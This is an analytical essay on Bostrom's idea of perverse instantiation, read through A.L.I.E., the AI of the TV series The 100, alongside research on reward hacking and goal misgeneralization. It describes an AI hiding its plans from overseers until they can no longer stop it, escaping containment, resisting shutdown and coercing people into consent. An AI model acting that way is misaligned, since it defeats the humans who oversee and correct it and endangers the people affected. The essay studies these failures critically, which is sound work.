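# A.L.I.E. in The 100 and the Problem of Perverse Instantiation

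## What perverse instantiation means

A.L.I.E. is an artificial intelligence in *The 100*, a post-apocalyptic drama that ran on the American network The CW from 2014 to 2020. Her inventor gave her the task of making life better, but she decided that the world's trouble was "too many people" and started a nuclear war. The two-part finale that ends her story is titled "Perverse Instantiation". Its first half aired on 12 May 2016, according to CBS News' *Perverse Instantiation* (2016).

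The phrase "perverse instantiation" comes from writing about the risks of very capable machines. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses it for a case in which a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses people in general intelligence, meets the criteria of its final goal but goes against its programmers' intentions in doing so. A final goal is one the machine pursues for its own sake. The criteria are the test, written in code, that an outcome has to pass. The intentions are what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the test, much of which never reaches the code. Perverse instantiation differs from a malfunction because the machine does pass the test.

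Bostrom counts perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, which end in an existential catastrophe and so leave nobody a second try. Only a project that gets nearly everything right can build a system powerful enough to fail on this scale. A project that gets most things wrong runs out of money or produces a system too weak to do more than limited damage.

### Smiles, electrodes and the trouble with rewording

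Bostrom's first example is the goal "Make us smile", which the machine meets by paralysing human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. Paralysis meets the goal more fully than telling jokes would, because a joke makes only some people smile for a few seconds, while a paralysed face smiles all day. It ranks highest by the only test the machine has, so choosing it is not a blunder.

The obvious fix is to forbid the trick by changing the goal to "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The machine then stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls those muscles, producing the same smiles. One could ban that too, but Bostrom doubts that any goal defined by outward signs of satisfaction will work, so he considers happiness itself. He supposes, only for the sake of argument, that the programmers could define happiness in code. Given the goal "Make us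 happy", the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

Bostrom thinks a machine built to maximise pleasure would more plausibly start by copying human minds into a computer than by implanting electrodes. It would give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and play that minute repeatedly on fast hardware. He calls this a bliss loop. Provided the digital minds count as "us", the loop yields far more pleasure than electrodes in biological brains, so a machine with this goal would choose it. Programmers who try to build in a conscience by giving the machine the goal of avoiding guilt fare no better, since it can remove whatever part of itself produces guilty feelings.

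Each repair fails for much the same reason. John Danaher, summarising the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), attributes the failure to filters that people apply without noticing. Someone who writes "make people smile" thinks of jokes because people would not normally consider paralysis. A machine without those filters searches all the possible solutions, including ones its programmers never considered.

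The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more mathematical version in 2014, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces. Suppose a system optimises an objective that depends on only k of the n variables in its world. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against the objective and may improve the result slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the solution can be very bad for them. In the smiling case, the objective depends on the position of the mouth but not on whether people can eat, speak or object. Adding a clause about facial muscles brings one more variable into the objective and leaves the rest unconstrained.

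A commenter on Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* (December 2014) thought that one sufficiently broad clause could rule out every perverse solution. The proposed goal was, roughly, to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The commenter argued that any perverse solution would break the last condition, and that a machine unable to grasp that condition presumably couldn't grasp "make ten paperclips" either. It's a good objection, but "as usual" is harder to define than a paperclip, which is a piece of bent wire of known dimensions, because it covers nearly everything anyone values. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out the premise behind this difficulty, though it takes no side on the larger argument the premise belongs to. Concepts such as "happiness",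 "humans" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are difficult to ground in physics and therefore to capture formally. Bostrom says that convincing yourself you have found a safe goal is much easier than finding one, though he doesn't say that finding one is impossible.

### Knowing what people meant

A natural objection is that a superintelligence would know that nobody who asks for happiness wants to become a one-minute recording.

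Bostrom agrees that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would use its knowledge of their intentions only as a means to that goal. It might study those intentions so that it can act as if it shared them, since reassured programmers are less likely to switch it off or change its goal.

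He illustrates this with an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this in roughly ordinary ways, by giving helpful answers, having a delightful manner and making money. As it grows more capable it pleases the sponsor more, and all the evidence suggests that the design works. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and more reliably so. If it is already too powerful for anyone to stop, it implants them. If not, it may hide the idea until it is. Its goal stays the same throughout while its options for achieving it expand, so a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

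Bostrom argues that if a machine's goal is the specification it was given, more intelligence makes it better at meeting that specification but does not by itself make it pursue the intention behind it. Critics dispute whether anyone would build a machine with that kind of goal.

Folklore and fiction described the problem first. King Midas's touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, the sorcerer's apprentice enchanted a broom that would not stop fetching water, and the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" grants a wish for £200 as compensation for a son's death in a factory. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied such tales to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine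 may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

### Neighbouring terms

Writers on AI use several other expressions for trouble of this general kind, and popular accounts tend to run them together.

A *misspecified objective* is a goal or score that omits or misstates something its designers care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines this more precisely. Let V be what the developers want and P be the proxy, the score used in training. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve V's ranking of the possible outputs. In Bostrom's smiling case, V ranks a good joke above a paralysed face, and P ranks them the other way round. Misspecification is therefore a flaw in the score, and it can exist for years without causing harm. The sponsor's AI had a misspecified goal from its first day, but the perverse instantiation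 began only when it used the electrodes.

Bostrom distinguishes perverse instantiation from other disasters that follow from a badly chosen goal. He imagines an AI that manages a factory, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The surplus of paperclips is a perverse instantiation, because making paperclips was the goal. He calls harm from the factories infrastructure profusion, a side effect of the means. The distinction is thin, and Danaher's IEET summary treats infrastructure profusion as just a special form of perverse instantiation.

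*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is the term researchers use most. It refers to an AI system getting a high score in a way its designers didn't want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is faulty, and the system does something that is valid under the scoring rules but misses their purpose. Bostrom's examples of smiles and electrodes are of this kind. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the system uses a glitch or an omission in its environment to get around the task. Designers can address the first kind by changing what earns the reward and the second by fixing the bug.

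Reward hacking already happens in systems that are not superintelligent, and it need not end in catastrophe. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a set of classic small safety tests as text and gave them to a range of language models, including frontier ones. Each test had a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. With no further training, the models systematically scored well on the reward but fell short on safety. Training them directly on the visible reward widened the gap, because they settled early on locally rewarding strategies and never found the safer ones. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

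That is strong evidence that capable systems exploit a gap between a score and its purpose. It is weaker evidence for Bostrom's full picture, in which a machine holds a single final goal and pursues it across the world, because a system can learn to game tests without having any particular goal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between models that exploit a faulty reward during training and models that exploit flaws in a task once they are in use. The training may often cause the later behaviour, but the two need separate study. The concepts overlap in what Bostrom calls wireheading, where a machine with the final goal of maximising its future reward signal seizes the mechanism that issues the reward and fixes the signal at its maximum.

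A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical coding system trained on programmers' judgements about which of two proposed code changes better implements a feature. The developers want useful changes, but the system has learned to pursue getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. So far, writing useful code has been the best way to get that click, so nobody can tell that the system has the wrong goal. This isn't perverse instantiation, because the system never adopted the goal that its developers set.

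Perverse instantiation is different from hatred. The sponsor's AI bears the sponsor no ill will, and the paperclip machine is indifferent to people. Schneier and Raghavan's September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies* argues that HAL, the murderous computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, turns on the crew because its objectives are irreconcilable, not out of malice. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* observed that many fictional genies twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, whereas the kind of agent Bostrom describes does exactly what achieves the goal and violates unstated wishes as a side effect. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* applies Bostrom's term to Ultron, the Marvel robot who sets out to save the world by eradicating humanity, but the term fits only to the extent that Ultron sincerely means to save it.

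### Bad criteria and a mistaken point of view

Bostrom's examples all look like failures of definition, which suggests that a better definition might help. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) treats this as half of the problem. It starts from four cases, two of which are Bostrom's smiles and electrodes. The other two come from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and in both a machine has the goal of making all people happy. One machine lobotomises everyone, and the other kills everyone so that nobody is left to be unhappy.

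The first problem they identify is badly specified criteria. "Happiness" is a vague word and a poor summary of what people want. Psychology offers richer measures, such as PERMA, which counts positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A population with frozen faces, electrodes or lobotomies would be unlikely to score well on all five, so a better measure plausibly rules out three of the four cases.

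Aliman and Kester change the goal "make all people happy" to "make all people flourish", using "flourish" in its full psychological sense, but the new goal still permits a machine to kill everybody. It also permits a secret genocide that continues until the few uninformed people left in future generations all flourish. This last case is the closest to A.L.I.E.'s claim that there are "too many people".

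One proposed explanation for these cases is the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment." Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The people who assign it behave like remote observers, scoring the well-being of whoever exists at the end and leaving out their own present reaction to the plan. When they read the plan, they are horrified and call it perverse, but the machine's instructions don't account for that reaction.

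A puzzle from population ethics shows the same pattern. Population A has about 10 billion people with very good lives, and population Z has about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism multiplies the number of people by their welfare. If a life in A is worth 100 and a life in Z is worth 1, A scores 1,000 billion and Z scores 10,000 billion, so Z ranks higher, a result most people find repugnant. But to people already living in a world like Z, a policy that leads to A might look far worse, since it could involve mass death or genocide. Aliman and Kester conclude that utility should be assigned to the whole transition, from the starting point through the action to the result, and should account for how people feel when they imagine it.

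The division is useful, though less clean than it looks. "All people flourish" is trivially true of an empty world, which is as much a defect in the wording as a mistake about perspective. A requirement to keep everyone now living alive and well would exclude both flourishing cases without appealing to present feelings, but it is another patch of the kind Bostrom distrusts. The same worry applies to the paper's own remedy, because a machine scored on people's reactions to a plan has an incentive to manipulate those reactions.

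## What A.L.I.E. does in the series

Jason Rothenberg developed *The 100* for television, loosely from novels by Kass Morgan, and was its showrunner. The story begins 97 years after a nuclear war. Descendants of people who were in orbit when the bombs fell live on the Ark, a slowly failing group of joined space stations. Its leaders send a hundred young offenders down to find out whether Earth is habitable again. Other people also survived on the ground, and the groups spend much of the series fighting. For most of two seasons, the show doesn't address who started the war. The Ark's people grew up hearing that it was "countries, politics", as John Murphy, one of the hundred, puts it.

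### The lighthouse tapes

The season 2 finale, "Blood Must Have Blood (Part 2)", gave a different answer in March 2015. Murphy and Thelonious Jaha, the Ark's former chancellor, reach an island while looking for a promised refuge called the City of Light. In a lighthouse bunker, Murphy plays a home video dated 10 May 2052. According to BreezeWiki's *Chris*, a man in the video explains that he lost control and that "she" got the launch codes, then apologises and shoots himself. Meanwhile, Jaha follows a drone to a mansion, where he meets A.L.I.E., who tells him they have work to do.

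After the episode, BuddyTV asked Rothenberg whether A.L.I.E. was Joshua, the military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He said he loved the film, but he described her as a "sentient computer program" that had a "hard take off" when she gained sentience. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it, too fast for anyone to respond. Rothenberg credited the idea to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, though Kurzweil is better known for predicting steady exponential progress than a sudden leap. He would say only of her motives that she had looked on mankind "for one reason or another" and ended the world. He left open whether the man in the video was her creator, and he listed what she wants among the big questions for season 3. Viewers didn't yet know that anyone had given her a goal.

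Viewers learned A.L.I.E.'s goal in "Wanheda (Part 1)", which opened season 3 on 21 January 2016, according to Rotten Tomatoes. Murphy has spent 86 days locked in the bunker, watching the old tapes until he can recite them. In one, from 2051, Chris introduces the scientist Becca Franko to the avatar of the AI she invented. A.L.I.E. didn't think she needed an avatar, but Becca did, so A.L.I.E. copied Becca's appearance. (Erica Cerra plays both.) Becca asks A.L.I.E. to state her core command. *Wanheda (Part 1)*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia The 100 Wiki, quotes the reply as "My core command is to make life better." When Becca asks how, A.L.I.E. says she would fix "the root problem". Becca asks what that is. "Too many people," says A.L.I.E., and Becca repeats the words as a question.

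The command is to make life better. It doesn't mention population, which comes up only when Becca asks for a diagnosis. Summaries tend to merge the command with the diagnosis, and even The 100 Wiki's plot summary of the same episode makes "fixing the root problem" sound like part of the command. In its account of the season 3 finale, the wiki's biography of Becca gives the core command as making life better "for mankind", which specifies who is supposed to benefit. The shorter version doesn't specify whose life should improve. It is the better evidence because it is quoted dialogue and the longer one is a paraphrase, although the quotation comes from a fan transcription and not a published script.

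### How the war starts

According to her biography on The 100 Wiki, Becca locked A.L.I.E. up in 2051 because of this answer. She then moved to Polaris, a space station, to work on a second version of the AI well away from the original.

The flashbacks in "Thirteen", which SciFi Stream's *Thirteen* dates to 3 March 2016, show what followed. The fullest account is BreezeWiki's *Thirteen*, though BreezeWiki mirrors fan wikis and so isn't independent of The 100 Wiki. In 2052 Chris calls Polaris in a panic because A.L.I.E. has broken through her encryption and escaped her Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. She is on the grid and has just got past the security of STRATCOM, the American nuclear command in Omaha. Becca realises that A.L.I.E. is after launch codes. When Becca's assistant, Peri Gordon, asks why, she repeats A.L.I.E.'s words, "Too many people."

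Becca orders Chris to release the "poison pill", a virus meant to kill A.L.I.E. He already released it ten minutes earlier, and A.L.I.E. has locked him out of everything. Becca can only tell him to get to the lighthouse bunker, where he will record the video that Murphy later finds.

The station's commander, Cole McAdams, then reports that 27 intercontinental missiles have left China for the United States. He manages to reach his wife and daughter before the signal fails. The missiles land, the United States fires back, and bombs fall on almost every major city. BreezeWiki puts the death toll at almost 11 billion, but doesn't make clear whether American officers or A.L.I.E. launched the counterattack. If the officers did, A.L.I.E. only had to start the war, and people continued it themselves. Those on the ground believed China had attacked, but on the bunker tape, two men who find Chris's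 body say that the news was wrong and that Chris let A.L.I.E. out.

The accounts don't quite agree on whether Chris released A.L.I.E. On the call, he says that she got out and that he has no idea how she beat the encryption, but in BreezeWiki's biography of him, he tells Becca that he released her. In his suicide message, he says that he tried to stop her but that it was his fault, which fits either a deliberate release or a careless one.

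Rothenberg told BuddyTV in 2015 that A.L.I.E.'s creator couldn't prevent the launch but trapped her afterwards. In TheWrap's *‘The 100’ Showrunner Breaks Down Shocking Episode*, he again said she was locked in the mansion for 97 years, until Jaha helped her out. It is a little odd that anyone could trap a program that had just beaten every other safeguard.

### The second A.L.I.E.

The flashbacks resume in 2054, when thirteen surviving stations are about to form the Ark. McAdams has learned from Peri that Becca's program caused the war, and he refuses to dock until she throws her new AI into space. Becca argues that the Ark needs it because she doubts that ordinary scientists can do the calculations everyone's survival will depend on. She also insists that this AI is a different kind of program from the first.

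The difference is where its values come from. In a line quoted in Tell-Tale TV's *The 100 Season 3 Episode 7 Review* (2016), Becca promises that "It will understand the value of life by coexisting with us." According to BreezeWiki, she also says that the AI will have a biologically based human conscience and will know humanity's "wants and needs" because it will share them. Physically, it is a chip with tentacle-like appendages. Lauren Sarner explained in a guide for Inverse that it goes in at the base of the neck and lets the AI fuse with the wearer's brain.

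Rothenberg described the contrast in much the same way to TheWrap. The first A.L.I.E. "does not understand what it means to be human", which allowed her "to essentially end the world in order to save it". The second version of the code cannot exist apart from human consciousness. Becca is therefore trying to build a machine that already has the wants a longer or more careful command would have to spell out, rather than repair her first machine with such a command.

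McAdams isn't persuaded. Becca injects herself with Nightblood, a serum that turns her blood black and protects it against radiation, puts the chip in her own neck and leaves in an escape pod. Alpha Station blows up Polaris for refusing to dock. On the ground Becca gives the serum to survivors. After her death the chip, which she called the Flame, passes from one Commander to the next. The Commanders lead the survivors' descendants, who believe that a Commander's spirit is reborn in the successor. Rothenberg called this "technological reincarnation". In the present-day part of "Thirteen", the Commander Lexa dies of a gunshot wound, and her priest cuts the chip out of her neck.

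The season 7 episode "Anaconda" complicates Becca's promise. She warns that the Flame will liquefy the nervous system of anyone without Nightblood, but thinks it would be far worse for the chip to merge with the wrong mind, because she designed it to amplify what is already there. Rothenberg told TheWrap in 2016 that the Flame deepens what is already in a person. This is a weakness in the design, because an AI that learns the value of life from its host depends on the host valuing life. Becca can only beg the friend who takes charge of the chip to choose well.

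### The City of Light

A.L.I.E.'s project in the present is the City of Light, a virtual world. In "Wanheda (Part 1)", Jaha explains that turning a nuclear warhead into a power source took the months of Murphy's imprisonment, and that A.L.I.E. needed it to complete the work she began with her creator. When Murphy says A.L.I.E. launched the bombs that ended the world, Jaha replies that she saved it.

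He then offers Murphy a chip, which its users swallow and call a key, and promises "No pain, no hate, no envy." Murphy turns it down, saying that those things are "the ABC's of me" and that without them there would be nothing left.

The offer is still a serious one. Hypable (2016) pointed out after the following week's episode that the City can keep people "alive" once their bodies have died, which would greatly help in recruiting sceptics. Its reviewer expected Jasper Jordan and Raven Reyes to be among the first to accept. Jasper is grieving for his girlfriend, and Raven has been in pain since an explosion damaged her hip. Both eventually took the chip.

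But A.L.I.E. can direct anyone who has taken the chip. She appears to them, unseen by others, prompts what they say and sends them to find new recruits. In "Join or Die" she uses Abby Griffin, a doctor and the mother of the series' heroine, Clarke, against Marcus Kane, who loves her. Tell-Tale TV's *The 100 Season 3 Episode 13 Review* (2016) describes how Abby goes to interrogate Kane and begins to seduce him. He realises that she has taken the chip, because the Abby he knows wouldn't choose such a moment. When questioning also fails, A.L.I.E.'s followers crucify him to make him submit.

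A flashback in the season 4 episode "Heavy Lies the Crown" adds a harsher case, summarised in BreezeWiki's entry on a farmer named Ilian. Under A.L.I.E.'s control, he kills his father and brother and tortures his mother to make her accept the chip. She believes a demon has taken him and keeps refusing. He is about to cut his own throat on A.L.I.E.'s advice when her control over him ends. He unties his mother, but she dies of her injuries.

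A.L.I.E. could presumably have had someone push a chip down the woman's throat. Instead, she tries to get the woman to agree to take it, though she doesn't care how she gets that agreement.

In "Nevermore", which aired in April 2016, Raven's friends free her from A.L.I.E.'s control, and she can tell them that A.L.I.E. has been looking for the second version of her own code because it is the only thing that can stop her (SpoilerTV, 2016). Raven then maps the program from outside and finds one heavily guarded "Citadel" inside the City of Light, according to TV Fanatic. Her allies also try to destroy the hardware. Charles Pike, another of the Sky People, smashes the backpack that carries A.L.I.E.'s program, but A.L.I.E. has just escaped to the part of the Ark still in orbit.

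### "Perverse Instantiation"

Before the first half of the finale aired, The TV Addict wrote that the title came from Bostrom. It added that the phrase might also suit Clarke, who by then would use any means to reach her goal. This explanation is the outlet's own and doesn't quote the episode's writers, whom CBS News names as Aaron Ginsburg and Wade McIntyre. The dialogue is better evidence that the phrase was chosen deliberately, because Becca says it to A.L.I.E.

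That happens in the second half, which aired on 19 May 2016. *The 100: Perverse Instantiation Part 2*, a long recap by the MetaFilter user suelac (2016), describes Clarke's plan to wear the Flame and swallow A.L.I.E.'s chip at the same time, so that she can enter the City of Light and find the kill switch. Clarke has no Nightblood, so Abby connects her to the bloodstream of Ontari, who does. When the supply runs short, Abby opens Ontari's chest and has Murphy squeeze the heart by hand, while people under A.L.I.E.'s control climb the outside of the tower to stop them. Inside the City, Clarke follows a trail of infinity symbols left by Becca, whose mind has survived in the Flame. Lexa, who has also survived there, holds off the attackers, and Raven opens a hatch to a copy of Polaris, where Becca is waiting beside a lever.

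According to The 100 Wiki, Becca then explains that Clarke's mind is now joined to the Flame and that only the mind in control can work the switch. A.L.I.E. appears and warns Clarke that pulling it will kill everyone. Becca says that A.L.I.E. is stalling while she upgrades herself with code from the Flame, and that A.L.I.E. will delete the switch as soon as the upgrade is finished.

Becca then asks A.L.I.E. to define "perverse instantiation". The wiki doesn't record an answer, but it does record Becca telling A.L.I.E. that the goal "isn't everything" and that how she reaches it also matters. Becca apologizes for never teaching her this.

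A.L.I.E. also argues that the City of Light is the only way to save the human race, because the old nuclear power plants are melting down and in six months nobody will be able to live on Earth. Clarke asks her to let people decide for themselves whether to stay. Becca answers that A.L.I.E. can't, because her core command is to make life better and she believes she is still doing that. A.L.I.E. finally offers to ease everyone's pain. Clarke replies, "You don't ease pain, you overcome it," and pulls the lever.

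When A.L.I.E. is destroyed, everyone she controlled drops to the ground in pain. Kane, who was strangling one of Clarke's friends, lets go. Jasper weeps. A commenter on suelac's recap worried about leaving him alone, since he had taken the chip knowingly, been happy for a while and then lost that happiness.

The warning about the reactors was true. According to The 100 Wiki's biography of Clarke, she passes it on, and season 4 follows the attempts to survive a second nuclear disaster. Viewers on the MetaFilter thread had already argued about the scene. One thought Clarke had no reason to believe A.L.I.E. when she made her decision, and another wondered why A.L.I.E. hadn't mentioned the reactors first. Both have a point. A.L.I.E. was playing for time when she raised the danger, and her followers had spent weeks torturing people into consenting, so Clarke had little reason to trust her even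 when she told the truth.

### What remains of her

Code that A.L.I.E. leaves in Raven's brain makes her far more intelligent in season 4, but also causes hallucinations of Becca, who urges her to go into space. Raven removes the code by stopping her own heart to "reboot" her brain, giving up the extra intelligence along with the visions. The Flame lasts until the end of season 6, when Raven has to delete it to save the girl wearing it. In season 7, the scientist Gabriel Santiago starts to repair the chip, but changes his mind and shoots it. Cerra returned as A.L.I.E. only for guest appearances, in Ilian's season 4 flashback and once more in season 6.

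## How well the story fits the concept

When Becca asks A.L.I.E. to define perverse instantiation, she answers that it is "the implementation of a benign final goal" through "deleterious methods unforeseen by human programmer," as transcribed in The Fandomentals' *The 100 Review*. This is close to Bostrom's definition, but his requires the machine to meet its goal in a way that violates the programmers' intentions, whether or not they foresaw it. *From Croesus to Computers* (2024), a book chapter that compares the idea with old tales of misread prophecies, also requires the result to be both unforeseen and harmful.

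Surprise is a poor test of perverse instantiation, though. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, suggests that writers on the subject may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated". When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it had calculated a human player would have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its designers hadn't anticipated the move, but they intended the program to win at Go, and it was winning. The war in *The 100* is nearly the reverse, because Becca didn't intend it but partly foresaw the danger. She heard "Too many people" in 2051 and was worried enough to lock A.L.I.E. up, even if she never pictured missiles. The war is a doubtful case of perverse instantiation by A.L.I.E.'s definition, but it can still qualify by Bostrom's.

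### The war

The war counts as perverse instantiation only if it violates Becca's intentions while satisfying the core command. It obviously violates her intentions, but it is much harder to say whether A.L.I.E. satisfied the command, because the series never explains how she measures a better life.

On most measures the war was a disaster. If A.L.I.E. wrongly expected the war to improve life by her own standard, she made a catastrophic mistake, but she didn't perversely instantiate her goal. The concept applies only if killing people improves life by some plausible standard.

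The following calculation is this reference's own, not taken from the series or Bostrom. Suppose there are 11 billion people and enough resources for 5.5 billion to live fully. Each person's quality of life is resources divided by people, up to a maximum of 1. The average is therefore 5.5 ÷ 11, or 0.5, and the total is 5.5 billion.

If the machine now kills half the population, the remaining 5.5 billion people have enough to live fully, so the average rises to 1. The total stays at 5.5 billion, because half as many people each live twice as well. A machine that maximises average quality would therefore rank the killing higher, and one that maximises total quality would rank both outcomes equally. Wolf-Brenner's example of an AI that reduces maternal mortality by sterilising every man has the same flaw, because the measure improves when nobody is left to have the problem.

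An obvious fix is to penalize deaths by subtracting c times the share of people killed from the average, where c is a number the programmers choose. Killing half then scores 1 − c/2, while leaving everyone alone scores 0.5, so killing half loses once c exceeds 1. Killing fewer people doesn't avoid the problem. Killing a quarter raises the average only to about 0.67, so at c = 1 it scores about 0.42, which is also below 0.5.

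But suppose the machine can also move everyone into a simulation that gives each person a quality of 1 and kills no one. With c set at 1.5, the options compare as follows.

| Plan | Average quality | Total quality (billions) | Average minus the charge for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill half | 1 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Kill 90 per cent | 1 | 1.1 | −0.35 |
| Simulate everyone | 1 | 11 | 1 |

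The simulation, which is the City of Light, scores highest. The penalty for deaths worked, but the score still doesn't account for whether people agreed to enter or can leave. The programmers could add penalties for entry without consent and for being unable to leave, much as Bostrom's programmers keep rewording "Make us smile".

The table also shows that a war as deadly as A.L.I.E.'s makes more sense for a machine that maximises the average than for one that maximises the total. Even then, the bombs would have to spare the resources, because the average doesn't rise if they destroy food and farmland as fast as they kill people.

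Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, looks for a way to prevent harms without listing each one. For example, a robot might kick a credit card under a fridge because nobody thought to penalise that. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, rewards the machine for doing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In tests in simple simulated worlds, this made machines more cautious even when Turner chose the other goals at random. A large enough penalty would probably have ruled out a nuclear war, because it would change anyone's ability to achieve almost any goal. It might also have ruled out most of what Becca hoped for, because improving life for 11 billion people would require changing a great deal.

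### The City of Light

The City is a much better fit because viewers can see what A.L.I.E. is trying to achieve. She wants to get rid of pain, and she does so inside the City. "You will be at peace. You will live forever," she tells Clarke in BuddyTV's *The 100 Recap Clarke Enters the City of Light*. Residents also lose their memories of what hurt them. This is very close to Bostrom's "Make us happy" example, except that people swallow a chip instead of having electrodes implanted.

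The City of Light is gentler than Bostrom's versions of perverse instantiation. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, cites one in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keeps them dosed with chemicals. The City has streets and ice cream, and TV Fanatic's *The 100 Season Finale Review* (2016) notes that its inhabitants can choose how they look. A machine that cared only about pleasure would have no reason to provide any of this, unless it needed an attractive place to show recruits.

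Some people also want to be in the City. Jasper misses it so badly that it's hard to argue that A.L.I.E. failed to make his life better as he saw it. The City is perverse because of how she fills it and because she won't let anyone leave. Unlike the programmers in Bostrom's examples, Becca can say what she intended, and she objects to A.L.I.E.'s method.

The Fandomentals' reviewer, Gretchen, thinks the plot contradicts itself. A.L.I.E. supposedly can't give people back their painful memories because that would hurt them, yet earlier in the season she does exactly that to Raven and tortures many others. The contradiction mostly disappears if she is adding up pain over time, horrible as that reasoning is. She can hurt Raven to make her submit because an endless life without pain outweighs a day of agony. But letting people leave for good would, by her reckoning, make them worse off from then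 on.

### Shutdown and consent

A.L.I.E. spends much of season 3 making sure that nobody can switch her off. CultureFly's *The 100 Season 3, Episode 14 Review* notes that her escape into orbit puts her out of reach of anyone on the ground. Before she goes after the kill switch itself, she has Jaha beat Ontari into a coma because Ontari could have used the Flame to get the kill code.

A machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being turned off. Turner proves that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. A reward function is a rule that scores the situations a machine can reach, and an optimal policy is the way of acting that scores best. Roughly, a machine that has been turned off stays in the same situation, while a machine that is still running can reach many others. Under most reward functions, the best-scoring situation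 will be one of those others. Turner extends the result to many decision-makers that fall short of optimal. The result describes a tendency across possible goals and doesn't prove that every machine will resist, but "make life better" is an easy case because A.L.I.E. can't make anyone's life better once she is off.

She also has a reason for secrecy. When Clarke asks why she tortured people instead of telling them about the reactors, A.L.I.E. replies that the last time she warned Becca of a threat to humanity, Becca locked her away and went to space to work on her replacement. Bostrom's machine also hides its plan to implant electrodes because it expects people to stop it if they find out, but it predicts this without having been locked up first.

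A.L.I.E. treats consent similarly. The core command doesn't mention it, so she values it only when it helps her. If some rule obliges her to get people's agreement, torturing them until they say yes is a second, smaller perverse instantiation within the first, because it meets the rule's literal requirement while ignoring everything that makes consent valuable.

A.L.I.E. doesn't understand people as well as Bostrom's superintelligence would. According to TV Fanatic, she has Abby hang herself in front of Clarke, expecting Clarke to give up the passphrase for the Flame, but Clarke refuses. A better judge of people might have filled the City by showing them around it and telling them the truth about the reactors.

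### The case against the fit

Vagueness is the most serious problem. Wolf-Brenner imagines a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich and gets ham and cheese from a cook who doesn't know about their diet. The cook hasn't violated their intentions, because nobody told the cook what those intentions were. Wolf-Brenner thinks Bostrom's smiling machine is in the same position, because "make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, who "us" is, or whether to maximise the number of smiles or how long they last. "Make life better" is vaguer still, so it's fair to ask how A.L.I.E. could obey it literally.

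But A.L.I.E. knows more than the cook, because she told Becca her diagnosis and Becca locked her up for it. She is like a cook who has seen a customer recoil from ham and serves it anyway, so she can't plead ignorance. Even a vague request can rule some things out. People disagree about what a better life is, but nobody who asks for one is asking for almost everyone to die. Wolf-Brenner is right that the programmer deserves the blame for a badly stated goal, and Becca accepts it when she apologises to A.L.I.E., but Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on who is to blame.

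The objection weakens the case for counting the war as perverse instantiation, since there are no known criteria to check the war against. It only slightly weakens the case for counting the City, where A.L.I.E. makes her standard fairly plain.

A.L.I.E. might also seem to be acting on her own judgement. Midas gets exactly what he asked for, but nobody asked A.L.I.E. about population. She decided that people were the root problem. If she was wrong about that, better information would have stopped the war, and the core command was not to blame.

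But any machine with a broad goal has to form beliefs about how to achieve it. Bostrom's machine has to work out that electrodes will make people happy, and that doesn't mean it chose happiness as its goal. The diagnosis also doesn't lead directly to the war. In the calculation above, "too many people" also means too few resources, and doubling the resources would raise everyone's quality to 1 without killing anybody. A machine would go from "too many people" to a nuclear war only if it gave deaths very little weight or none, and more accurate population figures wouldn't have fixed that.

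Megan Purdy doubts that A.L.I.E. is selflessly following a command. In Pierce, Figa and colleagues' *Seek Higher Things*, a round-table on the finale, she argues that A.L.I.E. presents herself as egoless but is capable of "spite and cruelty", and points to the scene in which A.L.I.E. takes the Commander's throne. If A.L.I.E. enjoys power, she is closer to a malicious genie than to Bostrom's machine. Purdy's reading is possible, but the story makes sense without it. The people A.L.I.E. wants to recruit are used to obeying whoever sits on the throne, and her cruelty nearly always gets her something she wants.

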